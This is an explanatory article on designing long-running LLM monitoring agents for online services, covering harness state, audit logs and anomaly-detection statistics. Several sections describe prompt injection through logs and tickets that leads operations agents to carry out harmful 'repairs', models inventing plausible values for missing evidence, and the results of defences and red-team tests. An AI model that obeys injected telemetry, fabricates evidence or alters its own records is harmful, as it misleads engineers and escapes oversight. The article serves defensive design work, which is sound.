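# Keeping Long-Running Monitoring Agents Bounded and Auditable

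## What a monitoring agent is and how it runs

A monitoring agent is a system in which ordinary software repeatedly runs a language model, on a schedule or when an alarm goes off, to examine data and then report or act on it. Companies mainly use these agents to look after online services. The agent reads a service's telemetry (metrics, logs, and traces of individual requests), looks for signs of trouble, and either tells an engineer or starts a repair. Other agents monitor security logs, compliance or spending in the same way. Because these agents run for months, mostly unwatched, their owners need limits that hold without supervision and records they can trust afterwards.

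A monitoring agent starts without a person and chooses which logs to read next. A fixed alerting script compares a number with a threshold and sends a message when the number is too high. It gives the same output for the same input, and it cannot find out why the number rose. A chatbot can reason about causes, but only after somebody asks. The AWS design guide *Observer and monitoring agents* recommends monitoring agents where traditional monitoring lacks adaptability or reasoning. It describes them as passive but lists automatic remediation among the responses they can trigger, so their output can lead to changes in the system they watch. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, calls a system "agentic" if it keeps state across steps, selects tools or actions, and carries out multi-step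 plans, possibly with human approval at some steps.

A hypothetical online service has 200 metrics, such as error rates, response times and queue lengths. Each produces one reading an hour, which makes 4,800 readings a day across the service and 144,000 in a 30-day month. No engineer will look at them all. The service's monitoring agent can read the metrics, logs and release history. It keeps notes from one run to the next and files reports in a queue for the on-call engineer. It can also start one runbook (a procedure the team approved in advance), which rolls the service back to its previous release.

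### One run, from trigger to report

A run is one pass of the agent. A clock, an alarm, a ticket or a webhook (an automatic message from one program to another) triggers it. Software collects the current readings, and a detector checks whether any of them is abnormal. The model then investigates by calling tools. For example, it queries a log, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next query. At the end, the model may write to memory, and it files a report or takes an action.

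Designers disagree about where to use the model. The AWS guide lets a language model identify the anomalies. A course by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a plain script for detection and starts the model only when the script finds something. For the 200-metric service, the course's design would run a lightweight script 720 times a month and the model only after an alarm. An engineer can also rerun the script on old data and get the same alarms.

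The course works through an incident at an insurer whose website shows customers the status of their claims and keeps each answer for 60 seconds before requesting a new one. At 13:52 a new release sets that interval to zero, so every page view now reaches an older system that accepts 50 requests a second and refuses the rest. At 14:00 the hourly script reads an error rate of 1.9%, against a 30-day mean of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. That is 85 standard deviations above the mean, outside even the widest control band (a range around the metric's usual level), which extends to three standard deviations.

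A configuration file maps that severity to a response tier, which sets what the agent may do. At this tier, it may open a pull request (a proposed code change that people review) or run the rollback runbook. The model finds the 13:52 release and starts the runbook at 14:02, and the previous version is live again at 14:04. The agent then writes a report covering the problem, the evidence, the action it took and its open questions, including who had wanted live status. An engineer reads the report and decides whether to fix the cause now, schedule the work or dismiss the finding.

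The script judged the reading abnormal, and a file that the team controls set out the permitted responses. The model only chose between two routes. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, stated the principle at the company's 2026 conference: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

This is a teaching example, and its timing favors the design. If the release had gone out at 14:01, customers would have had errors for 59 minutes before the hourly script ran. The insurer's agent also keeps no memory between runs. The agent for the 200-metric service would save a note, perhaps that a caching change had overloaded an older system, and a run three weeks later could start from that note, whether or not it was correct.

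### The harness, and where state sits

A language model takes in text and produces text. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, does everything else in the run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that executes between model calls. This code builds the prompt, runs the tool calls, formats the results, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. In earlier measurements that the paper cites, coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to 40 times in the number of tokens (units of text) they used per solved task, and the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another. A safety test of a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

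Shah and Kathrotia divide the agent's state among four stores, and add a separate one for the harness's own control records.

| Store | What it holds | In the 200-metric service | What can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | The text in front of the model now | The alarm, and the log lines just fetched | The harness shortens it when it grows too long |
| Session history | The full transcript of one run | Every query since the alarm | A rollback cuts off the abandoned steps |
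| Persistent memory | Records from earlier runs | The note about caching | The agent writes to it |
| Environment | Whatever the agent acts on | The live release, the logs, the report queue | The agent, the engineers, customers and attackers |
| Control store | Approvals, settings and the audit log | The response tiers, the count of rollbacks | The harness and its owners only |

The last row is needed because none of the other four is a safe place for a rule or a record. Suppose the team allows one rollback a day and the agent keeps the count in its own memory. A careless summary can lose the count, and a hostile line in a log can cause the model to reset it. A log file on a server that the agent administers is also unsafe, because the agent can delete it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore put active approvals and the audit log where the agent has no write access. They assume an honest harness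 and an operator who does not rewrite the store, and their design offers no protection if either assumption fails.

Much can also go wrong when the harness moves material between the stores, such as when it adds a tool result to the working context, replaces a long transcript with a summary, writes a note to memory, or sends an action to the live service. Shah and Kathrotia sort the failures into three kinds: the harness lets in unchecked content, loses something when it rewrites, or restores only part of the state after a rollback. Each transfer is also a convenient place for a check, because ordinary code handles it and can record what was moved.

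### Two meanings of "long-running"

An agent can be called long-running in two senses. In Anthropic's course, the schedule is what lasts. A timer or a webhook starts each run afresh in a sealed container, and no state carries over to the next run. Cloudflare's guide *Long-running agents* describes an agent with a lasting identity, which "exists continuously but runs intermittently". Cloudflare's hosting platform unloads the agent after about two minutes without work. The agent keeps its database, schedules and saved checkpoints but loses variables in memory, timers and open network requests. A web request, an email, a call from another program or a stored alarm wakes it again. Part of the appeal is lower cost, since of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need computing power at any moment.

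Stateless runs are easier to confine. The container can carry a time limit, and the harness provides a fixed list of tools at the start. A hostile instruction in a log line disappears when the run ends, unless it gets into a report or changes something in the environment. But a stateless run cannot keep totals across runs. Suppose the 200-metric agent rolls back a release at 14:00, the errors continue because the release was not the cause, and the 15:00 run rolls back another. The service is now two releases behind, even though each run stayed within its limit of one rollback. Similarly, a spending cap of 50 cents a run permits $360 a month if the model runs every hour. Limits on totals need a counter in the control store, which the harness checks before each run.

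A durable agent can keep such totals from one waking to the next, though the limits themselves should still be stored where the agent cannot change them. It can also ask an engineer a question, sleep for two days and resume when the answer comes. But it has no natural end. Its schedules are stored in a database, so if someone kills the process, the next alarm wakes the agent again. Cloudflare leaves the developer to decide what happens after a crash, and a checkpoint in the wrong place can make the agent repeat an action it has already taken. For work started by outside events, Cloudflare offers a key that identifies each request, so that a repeated delivery does not repeat the visible action. The agent also accumulates data. Cloudflare warns that a three-month conversation will exhaust the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) unless somebody manages it, and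 its sample code archives finished tasks after 30 days.

That accumulation also makes a durable agent harder to audit. The transcript of a stateless run holds nearly everything that could have influenced the model, but a durable agent may act in June because of a note from March. Shah and Kathrotia therefore require the harness to keep the transcript passages that a memory is based on for as long as the memory lasts.

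### Two commercial products

AWS sells an agent of this kind, now called AWS Ops Agent. It launched as a preview on 2 December 2025 under the name AWS DevOps Agent (AWS, 2025) and became generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026). A ticket, an alarm or a webhook starts an investigation, and customers can also schedule their own agents, for instance to search the past day's logs for anomalies. According to AWS's deployment guide, the agent learns which resources exist and how they depend on each other, correlates the telemetry, reviews recent changes, and then tests hypotheses with further queries. An "Agent Space" sets which accounts and tools the agent can reach, and AWS advises customers to match each space to one on-call team's duties. The agent has kept memories of past investigations since June 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*. It also keeps a journal of every reasoning step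 and action, which it cannot modify afterwards, so the journal is a control store in the sense above. The agent's authority has grown quickly. According to the security documentation that AWS had online in June, the agent's tools could not change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. AWS's *Document history* then records the addition of "directed actions", which are operations the agent carries out at an operator's request, on 25 August, and of repair plans that run one stage at a time on 2 December. AWS promises on its current feature page that no such operation runs until a person approves it, but a security review from June would still be out of date.

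Microsoft's counterpart is Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent* lists two kinds of trigger, incidents and schedules. The agent reads metrics and logs from Azure's own monitoring tools and from outside ones such as Grafana, along with code repositories and incident tickets. Through custom runbooks and subagents (specialised helper agents), it can automate any operation that Azure's command-line interface offers, unless permission settings restrict it. It also remembers every investigation and runs background analysis between requests. Microsoft presents the resulting change as a benefit, saying the agent helps with diagnosis on the first day, knows common failures and the team's escalation habits within a week, and suggests preventive measures within a month. This change also makes the agent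 harder to vouch for, because it may behave differently a month after the team tested it, even if nobody has changed a setting.

### How an agent involves people

AWS has also published a smaller design that shows the ways an agent can bring a person in. Keshavanarayana, in *AgentWatch*, a post on AWS's own blog, presents an agent that checks a company's cloud resources every 15 minutes and reports to the chat service Slack. HKU SPACE's *AgentWatch*, a repost of the AWS text by a Hong Kong college, sets out three patterns:

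- **Notify.** The agent reports what it found and does nothing more. AgentWatch posts a summary of alarms, critical issues and resource health after each check.
- **Question.** The agent asks for guidance when it is unsure, for example whether to attempt a repair or call the on-call engineer.
- **Review.** The agent proposes an action, such as a change to a scaling policy or an alarm threshold, and a person approves it, rejects it or edits it first.

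These three patterns offer different guarantees. Notifying is safe as long as the agent has no tools that change anything, but a check every 15 minutes produces 2,880 reports a month, far more than people will read. The question pattern works only if the model detects its own uncertainty, so it doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong. Only review can limit what the agent does, and only if the harness blocks the action until the reviewer answers. Some approvals also need more thought than others. For example, approving a higher alarm threshold changes what the agent will detect from then on.

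The published AgentWatch code is also neither clearly stateless nor clearly durable. The agent stores a conversation's memory under a session name, and the code uses a single default name when the calling program doesn't supply one. One parameter that few reviewers would think to inspect may therefore determine whether Tuesday's check can draw on Monday's conversation.

### "Bounded" and "auditable" as things to test

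An agent is bounded if something outside the model enforces limits on its reach, its spending, its duration and the damage it can do. Bilal and colleagues describe reach, for any level of autonomy, with three lists: read-only tools, tools that can change something, and gates that the agent cannot bypass. For the 200-metric service, the read-only tools cover metrics, logs and release history. The agent can change its memory, the report queue and, through the runbook, the live release. The response tiers are the gate. The team might also cap monthly model costs, limit each run to ten minutes, and allow at most one rollback a day.

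Each limit should be tested by having the model try to break it and checking whether anything blocks the attempt. A sentence in the prompt fails this test because only the model applies it. In its security guidance for agents, AWS also asks for deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning and does not accept prompt instructions as a substitute. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of developers' instruction files for agents, in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence for safe operation is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change configurations. The runbook therefore needs stricter tests than the log queries.

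An agent is auditable if someone else can establish later what it did, on what evidence and by whose authority. For any action, such as the insurer's rollback at 14:02, a person who was not involved should be able to find the reading that raised the alarm, the data and notes the model received, the version of the tier file in force, and who approved the runbook, using only records the agent could not have altered. The agent's own report is not enough, because it can misstate the model's inputs or the reason for the action. Many existing logs would fail this test. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed the recorded runs of existing agents through an automatic rule checker and found that the logs rarely included approvals and none had timestamps.

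## Data sources that can be wrong or hostile

A monitoring agent gets all its information about the service from data sources, and any of them can be misleading. Metrics can stop arriving or change units, and runbooks can describe servers that the team has retired. Anyone who can file a ticket or edit a wiki page can add text that the model will read. Anyone who can send the service a request can do the same, because logs often repeat parts of requests word for word. Bilal and colleagues therefore include compromised operational evidence in their threat model for operations agents.

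### Faults without an attacker

Suppose the program that collects error counts for the 200-metric service crashes at 02:00. If the harness fills the gap with zeros, the 03:00 reading shows an error rate of zero and the detector raises no alarm. A completeness check catches this by counting the readings each hour. If only 197 of the expected 200 arrive, the harness reports the three missing metrics as a fault. Missing readings must also stay distinct from zeros at every step, including in the model's input.

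Logs are harder to check because nobody knows how many events an hour should produce. An empty search result can mean that there were no errors or that the logs never arrived. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) solve this by having each source assign consecutive numbers to its records and sign the records in batches. If record 4,513 follows record 4,256, a batch of 256 is missing. The collector also regularly saves the latest number elsewhere, which reveals whether someone has cut the log short. Each query result carries a receipt that marks it as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap.

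He and Yu tested the receipts with 60 questions about whether a healthy service had also failed during a neighbouring service's incident. Agents reading conventional telemetry wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases, and agents with receipts never did. In 30 further trials, they deliberately dropped some data, and the receipts flagged the loss every time. But a receipt covers only what the service records. If no developer wrote code to log failed payments, a complete log will contain none, even when customers cannot pay.

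Missing data is especially risky with a language model because the model tends to fill the gaps. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe an agent they built to investigate break-ins to cloud accounts. They warn that a model given a ten-field report form but evidence for only six fields will fill in all ten with plausible values. In a benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents had the most trouble recovering when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code. The harness should therefore give the model an explicit "no data" marker when data is missing.

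Data can also arrive late. If the logs are seven minutes behind, a run at 14:02 finds no errors after 13:55, and the agent may conclude that the trouble is over. A freshness check compares the time of the newest record with the current time, and the harness tells the model the time up to which each source has data. Differences between servers' clocks can also make events appear in the wrong order. If two clocks differ by two minutes, a release logged at 13:52 may have happened before errors logged at 13:51, and so could have caused them.

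A changed format can pass both checks. If a release switches response times from seconds to milliseconds, a reading of 0.2 becomes 200, and the detector treats this as a severe slowdown. A method by He and Yu identifies each data format by a fingerprint of its full definition, including field names and units, so any declared change produces a new identifier. For existing feeds, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking tool outputs for unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized strings. Neither method catches a unit change if the developer doesn't update the definition.

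Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each document's source, author and freshness, plus a fingerprint that reveals unexpected edits. Age alone is a poor guide to whether a runbook still works. A rollback procedure may stay correct for two years, or become wrong within a month because the team replaced a database it names. It is better to send a runbook back for review whenever a system it mentions changes.

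A reading can pass all these checks and still be wrong, so the most important readings need a second, independent source. For the error rate, this could be a probe outside the company's network that loads a page every minute. Two dashboards that use the same collector are not independent, because a fault in the collector corrupts both. If the service reports no errors but the outside probe fails, the agent should report the disagreement and take no action on the release. Duplicating all 200 metrics would be expensive, but the team can add a second source for the few that can lead to a rollback.

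### Text that outsiders write

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by putting text in the data that they want the model to obey as an instruction. Telemetry is a convenient place to put such text. For example, an error log may contain the username that a visitor typed at a failed login. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that cloud providers also record file names, request parameters and browser descriptions exactly as the client sent them. Providers are right to do this because investigators need the originals, but it means that a model reading the log also reads text written by strangers.

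Manivannan and Alharthi describe three possible results. The agent may report the attacker's version of events as fact, it may make queries outside its task, or invented evidence may reach an analyst who trusts the agent because its earlier reports were sound. They propose separating provider-generated fields from client-supplied ones, then shortening, escaping and marking the client's text before passing it to the model. Their prototype separates the fields only to group events into sessions. They consider the rest necessary before production use.

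In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that attackers can manipulate operations agents through application logs. Without prior knowledge of the target, they caused test applications to log misleading explanations of errors. In about nine trials out of ten, the agent recommended or carried out the harmful "repair" the researchers wanted. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the figure is a poor estimate for current models.

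Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure and on engineers rarely needing a visitor's exact words to diagnose a fault. Before deployment, the tool sends a harmless marker string through the application's inputs and searches the telemetry for it to find where outsiders can write. For each entry that contains the marker, a language model drafts a template separating the outsider's value from the rest of the line, and automatic checks test the template. During operation, ordinary code replaces each outsider-supplied value with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused 400 errors. Human engineers keep the original log.

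AIOpsShield needed between 12 and 132 templates for each of the three test applications. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. Across 12 fault scenarios with three runs each, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it. Both figures are about half of the 36 runs, so the test could not have detected a modest loss of usefulness. The agent will struggle with a fault that depends on the hidden value, such as a username containing a character that crashes the login page. Protection depends on the marker reaching every input. A new release can add a log line that no template covers, so the team should repeat the setup with each release. AIOpsShield does not protect against hostile text in other material, such as a poisoned runbook.

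### Typed fields instead of free text

Sanitization cleans up logs that developers wrote for people, whereas He and Yu's Agent Telemetry Protocol changes what the service emits. Each record contains typed values in a fixed order, such as a component's name, its old and new states, and an exit code, so a number field cannot hold a sentence. Error messages and other free text go into separate storage, and the record holds only a reference and a fingerprint. An agent that needs the text must request it, and the harness delivers it between markers that identify it as untrusted.

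The researchers created 120 incidents in two test applications and had agents diagnose them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent used 34,180 tokens per incident when reading conventional structured logs and 11,460 when reading compact typed rows. A gateway that tracks each component's state and returns only the relevant part reduced this to 3,820, 88.8% fewer than with conventional logs. The gateway also raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false diagnoses, from 0.867 to 0.953.

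He and Yu then planted 50 injections in request headers and error messages. The agent obeyed 39 of them when reading plain text logs and 31 when reading conventional structured logs. It obeyed none with either the typed rows or the gateway, and GPT-4o also obeyed none in those two configurations. With 50 random attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 6%. The agent never opened the free text in 48 of the 50 trials in each configuration, so only two trials per configuration tested whether the "untrusted" markers work, which is far too few to justify relying on them.

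Adopting the protocol takes a lot of work because developers must change how each service reports its state, and software from other companies will keep producing plain text. The protocol also relies on the machines that sign the records, so an attacker who controls one can sign false readings. Even accurate records can mislead an agent. A visitor who sends thousands of faulty requests raises the true error count, and the agent might roll back a healthy release in response, even though it never read any injected text.

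### Labels that follow the data

An agent sometimes has to read free text, for instance a customer's ticket. Provenance labels let it do so while restricting what it may do afterwards. The harness attaches labels to data when a tool returns it, and anything derived from the data inherits them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual pair: an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or secret). When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value of each label. With the symbol ⊔ for "combined with":

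(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

So if the agent combines an internal customer list with a stranger's ticket, the result can neither justify an action nor leave the company.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies two rules before a tool call. A consequential action may proceed only if it was based entirely on trusted data. Information may go to a recipient only if that recipient has permission to read all the data it was derived from. Ordinary code enforces both rules, so text in a log cannot change them.

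Applying the integrity rule without refinement would disable the 200-metric agent, because one visitor's username in a log would make the model's whole context untrusted and the harness would refuse the rollback. FIDES therefore stores untrusted values in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. A second model, which has no tools, can read the contents and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no to "Did these errors begin after the latest release?" The team's policy can accept a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit of information. Hostile text could still change a "no" to a "yes" and cause an unnecessary rollback, but it could not add a new action.

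Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to test FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. There were 152 successful injections against a basic agent. There were none against FIDES with its rules on, but 21 with the rules off, so hiding the text was not enough. The researchers left the fixed-form answers out of these runs, so the results do not measure the yes-or-no method. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

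| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

That is a large loss, although part of it occurs because GPT-4o handles variables poorly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. A better model will not recover all of the loss, because some tasks require actions that the rules forbid. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A monitoring agent that follows a runbook from an open wiki has the same problem. Before the team could label its runbooks trusted, it would have to move them to a place where every edit needs approval.

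*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the spread of labels differently. A screener, either a second language model or a small trained network, picks out the parts of the history that matter for the next step. The harness hides any other material that has stricter labels. If the step would still break a rule, the harness asks a person to approve it. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, it reduced the agent's usefulness by 7.4% or 10%, depending on the screener. Completion fell most on Slack tasks, to 33% and 22%, because many of them involve acting on text from untrusted websites. Nobody was available to approve actions in these tests, as would be the case for an unattended agent at night, so the harness skipped every doubtful action.

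Labels are only as reliable as the way they are assigned. In one office test, Zhong and colleagues labelled a user's own text as trusted although it contained a possible injection, and the system did not track it. Attackers can also imitate labels. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness should therefore derive the label from the tool call it issued, never from the returned text. It must also preserve labels when it summarises text or saves it to memory, where an injection can outlast the run. One untrusted line makes a merged summary untrusted, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

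For monitoring, the larger gap is that FIDES treats the agent's answer to its user as harmless and does not check it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the second model return an empty summary. A monitoring agent's main product is its report, and a false "all clear" does damage even if the agent makes no forbidden tool call. One remedy is for the harness to copy the detector's readings directly into the report and mark every statement that rests on untrusted text.

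### Screening tool results

A screen checks tool outputs for injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues argue that tools should return data, so a command in their output is a strong warning sign. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a commercial version for the company's coding agent. A probe scans web pages, files and tool outputs before the model receives them and adds a warning if it detects a likely injection. The model still reads the suspicious text, whereas AIOpsShield would have removed it. A separate classifier then checks whether each proposed action matches the user's request.

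Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

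These results are better evidence about the models than about the screen, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the extra safeguards, which left the screen almost nothing to stop. Ten attempts at one scenario also provide little evidence about other scenarios. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be about 4% of scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model in use. The harms tested also did not include a false diagnosis, which need not contain a command. Pasquini and colleagues tried three existing injection detectors on their misleading telemetry, and all three missed most or all of it.

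Screening adds less overhead than labels do. Auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens for each tool call and otherwise lets the agent work as before, but at the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. At night, a monitoring agent may then have to wait until somebody wakes up. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Rolling back a live service can be such a change, so the 200-metric agent also needs limits on its actions that hold when an injection gets through.

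## Detecting anomalies and counting false alarms

After the harness checks the incoming data, the detector flags abnormal readings. It can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm over ordinary variation, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one error increases the other. False alarms add up across metrics, so a rate too low to notice on one metric can overwhelm a team that watches 200.

### Control bands

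A control band needs two numbers. The mean (μ) is the metric's average over a reference period, which in Anthropic's course is the last 30 days of hourly readings. The standard deviation, or sigma (σ), measures how far readings usually stray from the mean. The detector converts each reading x into a score that gives its distance from the mean in sigmas:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The insurer's error rate has a mean of 0.2% and a sigma of 0.02 percentage points, so its 2σ limit is 0.24% and its 3σ limit is 0.26%. Walter Shewhart proposed limits of this kind in the 1920s, and 3σ became customary in industry. The *NIST/SEMATECH e-Handbook of Statistical Methods*, from the US standards institute, calls the underlying false-alarm rate "purely arbitrary". The right limit depends on how many needless searches the people in charge will accept.

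If readings follow a bell curve, one in 44 will be more than 2σ above the mean by chance, and one in 740 more than 3σ above it. A metric with 720 readings a month will therefore exceed 2σ about 16 times and 3σ about once when nothing is wrong. A detector that also flags low readings, such as a sudden drop in orders, raises twice as many false alarms.

A control band shows only whether a metric is behaving as usual. NIST distinguishes control limits from specification limits, which mark whether the product works as intended. An error rate of 0.27% is outside the insurer's band but may not bother any customer, and a service that has always been too slow stays inside its band. The team therefore also needs some fixed limits, such as an alarm whenever the error rate passes 1%, regardless of the recent average.

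### Catching slow drift

A fault that raises the error rate from 0.20% to 0.22% and keeps it there may go unnoticed for days, because each reading is still well below the 3σ limit of 0.26%. The Western Electric rules, from a 1956 quality control handbook, raise an alarm on any of three patterns across several readings: two of the last three are beyond 2σ on the same side of the mean, four of the last five are beyond 1σ on the same side, or eight in a row are on the same side. Each pattern is about as rare as a single reading outside the 3σ limits.

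According to NIST, a detector with 3σ limits in both directions raises a false alarm every 371 readings on average. Adding the Western Electric rules shortens that average to 91.75 readings. For 200 metrics read hourly, this raises the number of false alarms from about 13 a day to about 52.

Those figures also assume that each reading is independent of the last, which is rarely true of an online service. If traffic peaks during the day, a queue may be longer than its 30-day average for eight hours in a row, and the rule will fire every day. Comparing each reading with earlier ones from the same hour removes most of this effect but leaves less data. Thirty days contain 30 readings for each hour of the day and only four or five for each hour of the week. Shewhart's rule of thumb was to have at least 25 samples of four readings each before calling a process stable.

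A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches small lasting shifts more efficiently. The detector keeps a running total S for each metric:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

A CUSUM detector keeps a running total, S. Every hour it adds the new score z, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and resets S to zero if the result is negative. Ordinary scores average zero, so the allowance tends to pull S back down. A lasting rise in the scores makes S climb, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k should be half the shift the team wants to catch. For any given false-alarm rate, that choice detects the shift fastest. The common default, k = 0.5, targets a shift of one standard deviation, and h is usually 4 or 5.

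Suppose the insurer's error rate is 0.22, 0.24, 0.21, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.22% over six hours. The scores are 1, 2, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 1, and the running totals are 0.5, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5.5. With h = 5, the sixth reading raises an alarm, although no reading has reached the 3σ limit and none of the Western Electric patterns has appeared.

The following table gives the average number of readings before an alarm, from NIST's figures for k = 0.5. The sums detect only rises, so the false-alarm figure for the 3σ limit also counts only high readings.

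| Lasting rise in the metric | Cumulative sum, h = 4 | Cumulative sum, h = 5 | 3σ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 336 | 930 | 741 |
| 1σ | 8.4 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2σ | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3σ | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 4σ | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With h = 5, the sum detects a one-sigma rise in about ten hours, compared with 44 for the 3σ limit, and raises fewer false alarms. The 3σ limit detects rises of three sigma or more sooner, so it makes sense to run both, though running both adds their false alarms together.

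The script must save the 200 running totals in the control store between runs. A missing reading should leave its total unchanged. If the harness recorded a gap in the insurer's error rate as zero, the score would be −10 and would erase any accumulated total.

### From one metric to 200

Anthropic's course calculates its false-alarm figures for a single metric and advises teams to start with one that has a stable baseline. The hypothetical service has 200 metrics, which produce 144,000 readings a month. About one reading in 44 exceeds 2σ by chance, causing about 3,280 false alarms a month, or 109 a day. About one in 740 exceeds 3σ by chance, causing about 194 a month, or 6.5 a day.

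Suppose the service also has 20 real faults in the month, each visible in one reading, and the 3σ limit catches 18 of them. The team receives 212 alarms, of which 18 (8.5%) are real. The detector has caught 90% of the faults, but an engineer who opens an alarm will usually find nothing wrong.

This is the base-rate effect. If π is the share of readings that contain a fault, d the share of faults the detector catches, and α the share of healthy readings that raise an alarm, then:

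share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

In the example, π is 20 in 144,000, d is 0.9 and α is 0.00135. Because faults are so rare, improving d hardly helps. Catching all 20 faults would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 9.3%, while cutting α to a tenth of its value would raise it to 48%.

The next table applies the formula to three limits, assuming that a 2σ limit would catch all 20 faults and a 4σ limit would catch 15.

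| Limit | False alarms a month | Hourly runs with at least one | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 3,280 | 99% | 0.6% |
| 3σ | 194 | 24% | 8.5% |
| 4σ | 4.6 | 0.6% | 77% |

The third column matters because the course's design starts the model in read-only mode when a metric breaches 2σ. With one metric, noise starts the model about 16 times a month. With 200 independent metrics, noise would start it in nearly every hourly run, and the team would lose most of the saving from using a script.

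Bzik (2024) describes the same problem in a factory that makes 360 measurements a day and so gets about one false alarm a day at 3σ. Bzik, a former chair of the quality and statistics committee at the standards body ASTM, recommends a limit wider than 3σ, chosen to give a manageable number of false alarms but never set near a known point of failure. Bzik calls this advice controversial because it departs from common practice. In the 4σ row, the wider limit removes nearly all the false alarms but leaves three more faults undetected.

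Another remedy is to wait for a second high reading before raising an alarm. If successive readings were independent, two in a row above 3σ would occur by chance about once every four months across all 200 metrics. But the insurer's detector would then have taken until 15:00 to report errors that began at 13:52, so waiting suits slow problems, such as a disk filling up, better than a broken website.

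#### Correlated metrics

Metrics are often correlated, because one slow database lengthens many queues at once. Correlation doesn't change the average of 194 false alarms a month, but it makes them arrive in bunches. If ten metrics always moved together, a single stray movement would raise ten alarms. Before starting the model, the detector should therefore group alarms that probably have the same cause.

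A detector that examines several metrics together can also find faults that separate bands miss. Processor load normally falls when requests fall. If requests drop at night and the load stays high, both readings may be inside their bands even though the load is no longer falling with requests. Bzik warns that combining metrics can hide a change in one of them, and suggests keeping a separate, wider limit on each.

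#### Skewed data

The bell curve is a poor model for many operational metrics. Counts of rare events cannot fall below zero but occasionally jump, so their distribution has a long upper tail. NIST gives the example of a count that averages 0.8. Its 3σ limit is 3.48, which it exceeds by chance 0.9% of the time, nearly seven times as often as a bell-curve metric would. If all 200 metrics behaved like this, the service would have about 1,300 false alarms a month at 3σ instead of 194.

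For such metrics, the team can calculate the limit from a distribution that fits counts, or take a high percentile of past readings. A month of data is too short for the second method, because a one-in-740 reading occurs less than once on average in 720 readings. With either method, the team should run the detector on old data from healthy periods and count the alarms before trusting any formula.

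### A script or a model as the detector

A team can have a language model read the stream and decide what looks wrong, instead of using a script like the one in Anthropic's course.

*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 34 monitoring tasks, 29 with faults written by experts and five taken from real projects. The faults include memory leaks, full disks, overloaded processors and slow database queries. Agents had to choose and run command-line tools to find the problem in a running application. The best agent succeeded on 20.56% of the tasks.

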